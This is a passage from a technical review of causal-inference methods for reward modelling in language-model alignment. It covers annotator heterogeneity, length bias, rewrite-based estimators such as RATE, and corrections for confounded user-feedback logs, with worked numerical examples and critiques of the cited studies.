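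Raj found that separate estimates without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the shared conversion. Shrinkage beat the shared conversion once a rater had given at least five ratings, but did worse with three. A length coefficient would probably need more data than this, because a choice between two responses carries less information than a rating out of 100.

Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically significant relationship with any of the adjustments, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Shrinkage also has a drawback for unusual raters. It made predictions worse for 28% of people, and it pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average.

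### When objectives and prompts go together

Groups of annotators may differ in more than their taste for length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged the replies for helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and judged them for harmlessness. An annotator's objective therefore affected both the prompts they wrote and the replies they chose.

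An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which reply to an ordinary request is more harmless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used it to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the objective matched the type of prompt ranged from 0.5, where the two were unrelated, to 1.0, as in the original data. They then trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the annotator's objective:

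- The base model used the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model computed one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the objective from the representation, and training pushed the representation to make this guess fail.

The multihead model resembles a regression with separate slopes for each group, since both objectives use the same text features but can weight them differently. The adversary is meant to remove information about prompt type so that the outputs do not rely on it. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons in which the objective did not match the prompt.

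| Share matching in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model performed best as long as some mismatched comparisons remained. Its lead over the multihead model grew from 0.8 points at a share of 0.5 to 2.6 points at 0.9. At 1.0, all three models did only slightly better than guessing, and the adversarial model did worst. No method could learn from those data how people who care about helpfulness would judge replies to harmful prompts, because the data contained no such judgments.

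By contrast, accuracy on matching comparisons rose from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial model, so a developer who tested only on data like the original would have missed the problem. The experiment also assumes that the developer knows each annotator's objective, which is rarely true when users write their own prompts.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a correction for DPO that also relies on known groups. In HH-RLHF the groups are the two objectives, and in a dataset of Reddit posts they are 18 discussion forums. The method rests on a standard formula called backdoor adjustment:

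adjusted chance that A wins = sum over groups of (chance that A wins in the group) × (group's overall share)

Suppose two groups are equally common overall, but 90% of the people judging a certain kind of pair come from the first. A wins 80% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. The observed rate is (0.9 × 80%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 75%, while the adjusted rate is (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 55%. The formula is valid only if the recorded groups capture every confounder, as Le and colleagues state. A forum's name does not measure how good a response is, so adjusting for it would not remove the bias from substance.

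The training procedure also does not seem to make the adjustment. It adds each group's label to the prompt in turn and averages the loss, but it uses the same recorded choice every time, whichever group made it. With enough data, the best prediction under every label is therefore the observed 75%, which ordinary DPO would also learn. A true adjustment must estimate each group's choices from that group's own data. In HH-RLHF this would again require predicting choices for combinations that never occur. Le and colleagues report better results than with ordinary DPO, but some other effect of adding the labels may explain them.

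### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Many preference datasets do not record who made each choice. Without that record, personal coefficients cannot be estimated, and the average taste can also be impossible to learn. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with three equally common types of reader, who get the following rewards from summaries of different lengths.

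| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with long ones, because types B and C each choose medium 73% of the time and type A chooses it 5% of the time. By symmetry, medium also beats short. A standard reward model or DPO would therefore rank medium first, although no type strongly favors it. The anonymous data could show the same 50.3% if everyone were almost indifferent, so no amount of such data would reveal that long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward.

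Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain the direction of the error. When the features are normally distributed, the standard fit weights each person's tastes by how variable their choices are. Someone with a strong preference chooses almost the same way every time, so they get little weight. In the table, type A's strong preference for long summaries counts for less than the mild preferences of types B and C.

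Aouad and colleagues also show an exception to the impossibility: if tastes are distributed symmetrically around their average, the response that wins most of the comparisons also has the higher average utility. Their estimator therefore trains the reward to agree with as many choices as possible and ignores the margin of each win. In tests with simulated people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though their tastes were not assumed to be symmetric.

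With a linear reward, the method recovers the ratios between average tastes but not their sizes. The ratios would be enough to show that length is worth 0.2 as much as quality, if the analyst has measured both. Economists often assume that tastes are normally distributed, and therefore symmetric. The tastes in the table are not symmetric, because one type gains 3 from a long summary instead of a medium one and the other two lose 1. Tastes for length may also be asymmetric in practice, for example if most people mildly like detail and a few strongly dislike it.

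Linking just two choices by the same person provides information that anonymous data lack. If everyone had the same tastes, a randomly chosen person who compared medium and long summaries twice would choose medium both times about 25% of the time. With the three types in the table, this happens about 36% of the time, because people who prefer medium tend to choose it again. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much tastes vary and to correct DPO approximately. A developer could link choices with a random code for each annotator, without collecting personal details.

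They also tested what richer information could achieve, using Llama-3-8B and simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Collecting such labels is expensive because every type has to judge every pair, and the method discards judgments on which they disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

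In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider a population in which half the people have certain tastes and the other half have the opposite tastes. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. One comparison per person therefore cannot reveal how tastes are distributed, however many people take part.

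Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can. Suppose half the annotators gain 2 in utility for each unit of length and the other half lose 2. The three responses have lengths of 1, 2 and 3 units and are otherwise equal. The logit formula gives these shares:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

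The medium response is rarely anyone's favorite when tastes are divided, so its low share reveals the division. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier econometric result that such choices identify the whole distribution of tastes if the reward is linear in known features and the features vary enough. Real reward models learn their features from the text, so the result does not apply to them directly.

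The proof of the result about pairs covers only one comparison per person. If the same people compared two of these responses twice, those with strong tastes would usually repeat their choice, which would distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. But a few comparisons per person would still leave the full distribution of tastes uncertain.

When each annotator has an identifying code and makes several choices, Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm can sort annotators into types. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training a separate policy for each type with those probabilities as weights. This needs fewer parameters than a separate coefficient for each annotator, but the developer has to choose the number of types.

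An even split can also arise simply because annotators must choose between responses they would have called equal. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects this forced choice or lasting differences between people. Letting annotators declare a tie would help separate the two, since people with opposite tastes for length would still pick a side.

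## Can rewriting the responses replace an instrument?

A developer can have a language model make a finished response longer or shorter and compare the two versions, whereas an economist usually can't ask a carmaker to rebuild its cars with one feature changed. If the language model changes only the length, the two versions are equally good, and any difference in their appeal must come from length.

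In the running example, suppose an edit adds 2 units of padding to a response. Quality stays the same, so the longer version leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and annotators who compare the two versions choose it 60% of the time. The analyst can work backward from this share:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.2

This estimate is not shrunk like those from the other logits, because e, the merit that takes no extra words, is the same in both versions and cancels. About 400 such comparisons would give a standard error of 0.05.

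Annotators who see two nearly identical responses side by side may notice the padding and penalize it, which they might not do in an ordinary comparison. The developer could instead have different annotators compare each version with the same third response, but then e would no longer cancel and some shrinkage would return.

A reward model can also score both versions, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators. This measures how length affects the reward, which may differ from how length affects people's choices.

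### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, used rewrites to measure how strongly reward models respond to attributes such as length and sentiment. They told GPT-4o to change only one attribute, but it often made other changes, such as correcting typos.

One of their examples is an answer about video games that began in lower case, "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". The reward model ArmoRM gave it a score of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, which is 0.038 higher. When GPT-4o then shortened that version, the result still scored 0.147. Both rewrites tidied up the writing, and their scores differ by only 0.007, so most of the gain that seemed to come from length probably came from better writing.

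RATE therefore compares each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

- If the original is short, the effect is the score of the longer rewrite minus the score after shortening it again.
- If the original is long, the effect is the score after shortening and lengthening it again, minus the score of the shorter rewrite.

The final estimate is the average over all responses. It leaves out the original's score, so typos or clumsy phrasing that the first rewrite removed do not affect it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

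Reber and colleagues prove that this average is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same, on average, whichever way it changes the attribute. They must also add to the score separately from the attribute, so correcting typos can't raise the score more in a long response than in a short one.

To test RATE, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. A review's first letter should not affect its score. As they added more typos, the naive comparison of average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised its score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left it at −5.6.

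A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length rose as this correlation grew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate remained near zero.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of that comparison. They also found that OffsetBias, the model trained to remove biases from FsfairX, had improved less on length than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

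The conclusion about length may be too strong, because RATE classifies responses only as long or short and does not divide the effect by the number of words added. If natural long and short responses differ by 200 words and the rewrites by only 50, the naive estimate would be four times as large as RATE's even without confounding. Estimating the effect per word, as one would with an instrument, would make the comparison fairer.

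### Longer rewrites usually say more

Length also violates RATE's first assumption, because making a response longer or shorter tends to add or remove content. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was told to change only the length of a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, but its longer version began to explain the items.

Suppose GPT-4o lengthens a short response in the running example by 1 unit, and GPT-4o's tidier style adds 0.4 to the score. The table gives the estimated effect of length, assuming shortening removes the same mix of padding and substance that lengthening adds.

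| What the extra length contains | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Half padding, half substance | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.7 |

RATE removes the effect of style in both cases, but it gives the right answer only in the first. In the second, its estimate is 0.7, the same as a regression on length alone.

The two texts that RATE compares differ only in what the second rewrite changed. A developer could therefore start with short responses, have the model lengthen them freely, and take care that the second rewrite removes only padding.

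*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* provides evidence that this problem is general. It divides the appeal of a response into its desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. In controlled experiments, length affected judgments by changing the amount of information. Comparisons between natural long and short responses, or between loosely edited ones, may therefore mostly measure a preference for more information.

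Math is one of the better cases for rewriting. Fein and colleagues chose math questions for their length test because an answer can be shortened or lengthened while staying correct, and researchers can check that it is still correct. But correctness is only one part of quality, and the extra steps in a longer solution might help a student.

Some attributes don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it rewrote the question to be about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The researchers read samples to check for such cases and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout.

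### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also add edited responses to the training data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 edited pairs. The model changed length by adding or removing filler and repetition, and changed content by removing details or substituting other information.

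When a reward model preferred a long response A to a shorter response B, the researchers created versions of A shortened to B's length and scored each against B. If B scored higher than more than half of these versions, they attributed the original preference to length. This happened for 47% of the pairs. They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

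A rewrite can reverse the ranking even when the original preference was right. In the running example, suppose A has 1 more unit of padding and 1 more of substance than B, but B has 0.4 more of the merit that takes no extra words. A is better by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the edit cuts both the extra padding and the extra substance, B becomes better by 0.4. Someone using this method would then attribute the original preference to length, although A was better.

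A classifier checked whether the edits had preserved what they were supposed to, and it kept about 99% of the pairs. The edits may have been very accurate, or the classifier may have failed to catch bad ones.

The table shows the accuracy of one reward model before and after training on these data. Random guessing would score about 50% on RewardBench and 25% on RewardBench 2, which has four answers to choose from.

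| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2, instruction-following | 27.5% | 19.7% |
| RewardBench 2, math | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |

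The large loss on ordinary chat makes sense if the better answer there is often the longer one. The gain on safety is also unsurprising, because the right answer to a harmful request is often a brief refusal. After training, the model scored within 3 points of chance in every RewardBench category. It no longer favored longer answers, but it showed little sign of having learned to recognize quality.

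Kim and colleagues' method appears to have slightly reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2. They report that the average rose from 25.0% to 27.6% and conclude that the method does not compromise general performance, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, not 25.0%.

The last row of the table is also a one-sided test. It includes only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%.

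The results for policies are better. A policy trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the original reward model. The ordinary win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%, even though the new policy's responses were little more than half as long. This is hard to reconcile with the new reward model's poor accuracy on the benchmarks. Perhaps the model had learned to recognize the kind of degraded content found in its training pairs, and the benchmarks may not measure that ability well.

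Editing can also introduce a new spurious attribute. In the two kinds of training pair that Kim and colleagues describe, the edited response is labeled worse, so a reward model could reduce its loss by penalizing GPT-4o-mini's style. RATE suggests a remedy, which is to pass both responses through the rewriter so that both have its style.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length. Its method instead adjusts the weight on length for each prompt.

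### Reshuffling responses and changing the prompt

An earlier method avoided rewriting altogether. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, paired responses with prompts they weren't written for. The new labels followed two rules:

- If only one response was written for the prompt, it wins.
- If neither response was written for the prompt, they tie.

If a prompt is about tax, a short, plain answer about tax should beat a long, well-formatted answer about cooking. In these pairs, length and formatting no longer predict which response wins, and nobody has to list the surface attributes in advance.

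The method produces 14 new pairs for every original one. Liu and colleagues examined a random half of these and kept only those that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong. Adding them to about 700,000 original pairs gave 2.4 million training examples. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because its accuracy on difficult chat rose by 14 points. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning and from 97.8% to 96.5% on ordinary chat.

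They also used the reward models to label data for DPO. The table shows the resulting policies' win rates against GPT-4.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

RRM's policy had the highest win rate by both measures, and its responses were shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

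Liu and colleagues state that training on these data removes any causal effect of surface attributes on the predicted preference, but the new pairs don't guarantee this. A reward model could fit all of them by first checking whether a response is relevant and then rewarding length only in relevant responses. It would still favor the longer of two relevant answers, and the original pairs, which remain in the training data, would encourage this.

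Response-conditioned modeling changes the prompt and keeps the response fixed. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026) adds length instructions to existing preference data. For example, a 120-word response should score higher if the prompt asks for at most 150 words than if it asks for at most 100. Because the response is identical in both cases, no rewriting model can alter its content or style. The design resembles the earlier proposal to change the user's stated opinion while keeping both responses fixed.

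The paper reports that this training reduces length bias and improves compliance with length instructions across several models and datasets. The training pairs are used to train a reward model to treat length as something the user can request. We can't use them to estimate the coefficient b, because they don't measure how much annotators like length when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

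If rewriting is too unreliable, an analyst can compare natural responses that differ in one feature and are otherwise similar. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the result an isolated effect, which is the average effect of one feature when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. A natural effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature. In the running example, the natural effect of length is 0.7 and the isolated effect is 0.2.

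The method needs a numerical description of the rest of the text, such as counts of different types of words or a language model's internal representation. One model uses this description to predict the outcome, and another uses it to predict whether the feature is present. The second model's predictions are used to weight the texts so that those with and without the feature are comparable. For example, if the model predicts a 98% chance that a text is long but the text is short, it gets a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50. The final estimate is correct if either model is correct, provided the description omits nothing important.

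If it does omit something, the estimate has omitted variable bias, which Lin and colleagues bound as follows:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν grows as the weights become more extreme. As in the bound for double machine learning, the analyst has to guess C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted information matters.

A fuller description usually reduces σ because it captures more of what affects the outcome. But it also makes the feature easier to predict, so fewer comparable texts remain and ν rises. Lin and colleagues measure this tradeoff with a robustness value, |estimate| / (σ × ν), which is higher when more information could be omitted before the estimate's sign might change.

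They tested this on Amazon reviews, with simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words. To estimate the effect of one category, they adjusted for between two and nine of the others. The estimates moved closer to the truth as they added categories, because the improvement in prediction outweighed the decline in comparability.

The trade-off was harder to manage in Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where the researchers could compare their estimates with a clinical trial. One detailed representation, MPNet, left very few comparable posts. Compressing it to 200 numbers moved its estimate from outside the trial's 95% confidence interval to inside it. However, the estimates were so imprecise that all their intervals included both zero and the trial's result.

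The trade-off is especially severe for length. The full text determines length, so controlling for the text leaves no responses of different lengths to compare. Rewriting can create the comparable response that natural data lack, but the analyst has to trust the rewriter to change nothing except length.

### Finding the feature instead of naming it

All the methods that estimate the effect of a feature require the developer to name it first. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, instead search for the feature with the largest effect on an outcome. An unstructured treatment is one that can vary in many ways, such as a text or an image. In their main example, the treatment is a university course description and the outcome is how many students enroll.

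The method defines a feature by a score, the probability of treating a description as having that feature. It keeps the score between a small number ε and 1 − ε, so that no description certainly has the feature or certainly lacks it. With ε = 0.05, every score is between 5% and 95%. This keeps comparable descriptions available both with and without the feature. Among the features that meet this condition, the method selects the one with the largest estimated effect, and it can then revise a description to have more of that feature.

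Wibisono and Wang let the analyst specify which parts of the text must stay fixed, since an instructor can't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course. The search then covers only other features, such as whether the description is formal or direct.

For preference data, such a search might find surface attributes that a developer had overlooked, but it would not determine whether an attribute reflects quality. If the developer fixes the topic but lets the level of detail vary, the most influential feature could be one of substance rather than style. Rewriting responses to change their length fails to separate content from style, and a learned representation could fail in the same way.

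### When a rewrite is a valid instrument

A rewrite has to meet the same three conditions as any other instrument, and exclusion is again the difficult one. Relevance is easy to check by counting words. Independence holds almost automatically, because the developer has both versions of every response and can randomly choose which one each annotator sees.

A small violation may be acceptable. If an edit adds 1 unit of length and raises quality by 0.05, the estimated taste for length is 0.25 instead of 0.2. But if half of the added length is substance, the estimate is 0.7.

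Rewriting still requires the exclusion restriction, but it makes violations easier to find. Randomly instructing a model to be brief or detailed produces two separately written responses, which may differ in many ways. With a rewrite, a reviewer can compare the two versions and check whether any fact, step or qualification was added or removed.

Narrow edits are the safest. Removing bold formatting from a response, as Zhang and colleagues did, leaves its words unchanged, and a simple program can do it. If an edit requires a language model, the developer can have the model rewrite both versions, then check that reviewers who can't see which version is longer find the same content in each.

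Even a valid edit measures only how much annotators like one kind of added length. They may dislike a repeated conclusion but enjoy an unnecessary example. An estimate based on repeated conclusions would then understate the effect of length for a policy that pads its responses with examples, so the edits should resemble the padding that the policy produces.

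## What changes when the data come from users' behaviour in deployed products?

Users of a deployed product give feedback without being paid to when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, copy an answer, click a headline or upvote a post. These records are cheap and plentiful. They are also closer than paid annotations to the purchases economists study, because they come from people who wanted the answer for themselves.

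They also bring more of the problems of market data. An annotator usually compares two responses to the same prompt, so anything that adds equally to both utilities cancels. A thumbs-up applies to a single response, and nothing cancels:

outcome = quality + b × length + prompt + user + circumstances + error

If simple questions get short answers and leave users satisfied, for example, short answers will look better than they are.

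Users also decide whether to give feedback, and those with strong feelings are more likely to. Users choose what they read and which model they use, often for reasons that also affect their feedback. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. Outside events such as an election can change both what people write and how readers respond.

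Commissioned data largely avoid these problems because crowdsourcing platforms assign texts to annotators at random, as Lin and colleagues note. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed that annotators' objectives can still be a confounder when annotators write their own prompts. Random assignment also does not separate a text's length from its substance.

### Mondays and headlines

In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), Erfan Loghmani looked for such confounding on Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher on average than those posted on Fridays. Question scores followed the same pattern and rose and fell with the number of views, so the likely cause is heavier traffic rather than better writing.

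Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday, then used DPO to train a small language model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question. Pairing by question removes differences between questions but not between days. When only one answer in a pair came from a Monday, the Monday answer scored higher 958 times (52%) and lower 887 times (48%).

After DPO, the share of the model's answers containing "Happy" rose from 13.7% to 21.2%, and the share containing "Monday" rose from 9.1% to 11.8%. The increase in "Monday" is the better measure of the effect, because much of the extra use of "Happy" was in answers that never mentioned Monday.

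The greeting appears in every Monday answer and almost nowhere else. Adding a constant for each weekday would normally account for differences in traffic, but here it can't reliably separate readers' liking for the greeting from any increase in visits on Mondays.

A second dataset shows that logs can still be useful. The news site Upworthy tested alternative headlines on its readers in randomized experiments (A/B tests). Loghmani trained one model on pairs of headlines from these tests. He trained another on single headlines and their click rates, without the alternatives, to imitate an ordinary log.

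On new A/B tests, the first model scored 0.82 and the second 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the gap may be due to the amount of data, since the imitation log kept only about a quarter of the headlines.

Click rates also varied from month to month, which made the second model harder to tune. Loghmani penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. The best penalty was 18,000 on held-out log data but 50,000 in the A/B tests. The held-out data contain the same monthly swings as the training data, so a model that has learned those swings still appears to predict well.

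### Removing a known confounder

Suppose a rental site wants a language model to write titles for its listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may have been booked more often because they were cheap. A model trained on these records could describe a luxury riverside house as affordable.

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the effect of the confounders adds to the effect of the text:

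outcome = effect of text and other features + effect of confounders + error

The developer estimates the confounders' effect, subtracts it from every outcome and trains the reward model on the remainder. If a confounder is correlated with the merits of the text, an ordinary regression would give a biased estimate of its effect, so Loghmani uses an instrumental variable.

He tested this on sports headlines, with positive sentiment standing in for quality:

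outcome = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity of the topic + error

In one version, popularity depends on the region of the teams in the headline, with East Coast teams the most popular, and is unrelated to sentiment. In the other, which he calls entangled, sad events also draw larger audiences:

popularity = region score − 10.5 × sentiment + error

Substituting this into the first equation gives sentiment a total weight of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. Cheerful headlines therefore do slightly worse in the raw data, even though sentiment itself raises the outcome. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 headlines from policies trained on different rewards, and how many mentioned an East Coast team.

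| Reward | Sentiment, unrelated | East Coast, unrelated | Sentiment, entangled | East Coast, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.450 | 696 | 0.450 | 696 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Raw outcome | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Raw outcome, popularity in the text | 0.802 | 544 | 0.494 | 845 |
| Raw outcome, popularity as a number | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
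| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

Popularity is the only confounder, so giving the reward model the popularity figure should in principle be enough. This helped in the first version but hardly at all in the entangled one. One likely reason is that the headline already reveals both region and sentiment, so only the random part of popularity varies separately from the text. That part affects the outcome less than the outcome's own error does.

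An instrument avoids this difficulty by using a larger source of variation. The teams' region could be the instrument here, because it shifts popularity, is unrelated to sentiment and affects the outcome only through popularity.

The simulation is a favorable test because the developer knows the confounder, measures it exactly and correctly assumes that its effect is additive. It also calculates popularity from the teams named in the title, so in the simulation as written, naming a popular team would cause the outcome to rise. Naming one counts as a spurious strategy only because popularity is meant to be a property of the topic.

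### Why ignoring the attribute can fail

A later version of the paper, for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compares DeconfoundLM with methods that prevent the reward from depending on the confounder. One of these, ODIN, trains a reward to be uncorrelated with a named attribute. With entangled confounding, DeconfoundLM's objective score was over 16% higher than those of ODIN and the other baselines.

Methods like ODIN assume that the attribute has no effect on the true reward. That is a reasonable goal if the attribute is padding, but the price of a rental really does affect bookings. Suppose detailed titles raise the booking rate by 3 percentage points, and listings with detailed titles cost $100 more on average. If each extra $10 lowers the rate by 0.5 points, the price difference lowers it by 5. The three approaches then give detail different credit:

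| Approach | Credit for a detailed title |
|---|---|
| Train on raw bookings | 3 − 5 = −2 points |
| Forbid any correlation with price | 0 |
| Estimate the effect of price and remove it | −2 + 5 = 3 points |

The second approach gives detail no credit because any reward for it would correlate with price. The third gives the right answer only if the estimate of price's effect is right.

### Who gives feedback, and what silence means

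Loghmani's method deals with recorded confounders. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems in the feedback itself. It is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' factored reward model of the same name.

One problem is noise, since users sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge an answer. Suppose 80% of users like a response, but 10% of ratings record the opposite of what the user thinks. The observed approval rate is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74%. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true figure as (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 80%. CausalRM corrects for such errors in the reward model's loss.

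Users are also more likely to give feedback when they feel strongly. Suppose 80% of users like a response, but only 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 4% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Then 0.8% of all users press each button, and approval appears to be 50%.

CausalRM weights each piece of feedback by 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that the user would give it. Here each thumbs-up gets a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of 25, which restores the ratio of 80 to 20.

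The propensities are hard to know. If only half of users liked the response and 1.6% of both groups gave feedback, the clicks would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs an additional assumption or outside information, such as ratings from a random sample of users who were all asked to respond.

Wang and colleagues report that CausalRM improved results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, which test how safely a policy responds to harmful requests. They also tested the reward models on datasets with explicit ratings, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where the true preferences are known.

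Copying a response is harder to interpret than a thumbs-up because it has no negative counterpart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), a follow-up by Wang, Yang and colleagues, assumes that users copy a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act. If 60% of users like a response and half of those users are inclined to act, 30% of all users will copy it. The other 30% who like it won't, so they make up 43% (0.3 / 0.7) of the users who don't copy it.

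ImplicitRM estimates the probability that a user likes a response and the probability that the user acts, and uses both to divide the silent users into those who liked the response and those who did not. The table shows the share of the variation in true preferences that each method explained, where 1 means all of it.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
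| Plain propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did little because it still treated missing feedback as dislike. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, it outscored the method that treats missing feedback as dislike by about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses received feedback, and by about 0.10 when 90% did.

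The method is less reliable than "unbiased" in the paper's title suggests. A copying rate of 30% could mean that all users liked the response and 30% copied it, or that 30% liked it and all of them copied it. The training objective can't distinguish these cases, because swapping the estimated probabilities of liking and acting leaves the predicted copying rate unchanged. The proof avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the estimates are correct.

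These experiments simulated user feedback, and the simulated users' chance of acting on a response depended only on whether it was good. They therefore don't test the case that motivates the method, in which users often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, however much they enjoy it.

Even a perfect correction for silence would recover only what users like, including any taste for length.

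### Anchoring a large log with a small experiment

Randomized data can supply some of the information that logs lack. Lin and colleagues want to know how readers would respond, on average, to texts from a new policy, using an experiment that showed readers other texts at random. They weight each outcome by how much more likely the policy is to write that text than the experiment was to show it:

value of policy = average of (weight × outcome)

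weight = probability under the policy / probability in the experiment

Suppose half of the texts in the experiment were long and half short, with average ratings of 6 and 5 respectively. If the policy writes long texts 80% of the time, long texts get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and short ones 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The policy's estimated value is (0.5 × 1.6 × 6) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 5) = 5.8.

This estimate is unbiased because chance determined who read what, but it can be very imprecise. The doubly robust version adds a model that predicts outcomes, which the developer can train on a large confounded log:

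value = average of weight × (outcome − prediction) + average prediction for the policy's own texts

Suppose long texts in the log attracted generous readers, so the model predicts 8 for long texts and 5 for short ones. Its predictions alone would give the policy a value of (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 5) = 7.4. In the experiment, the model overestimates long texts by 2, so the weighted average error is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−2) = −1.6. Adding this to 7.4 gives 5.8 again.

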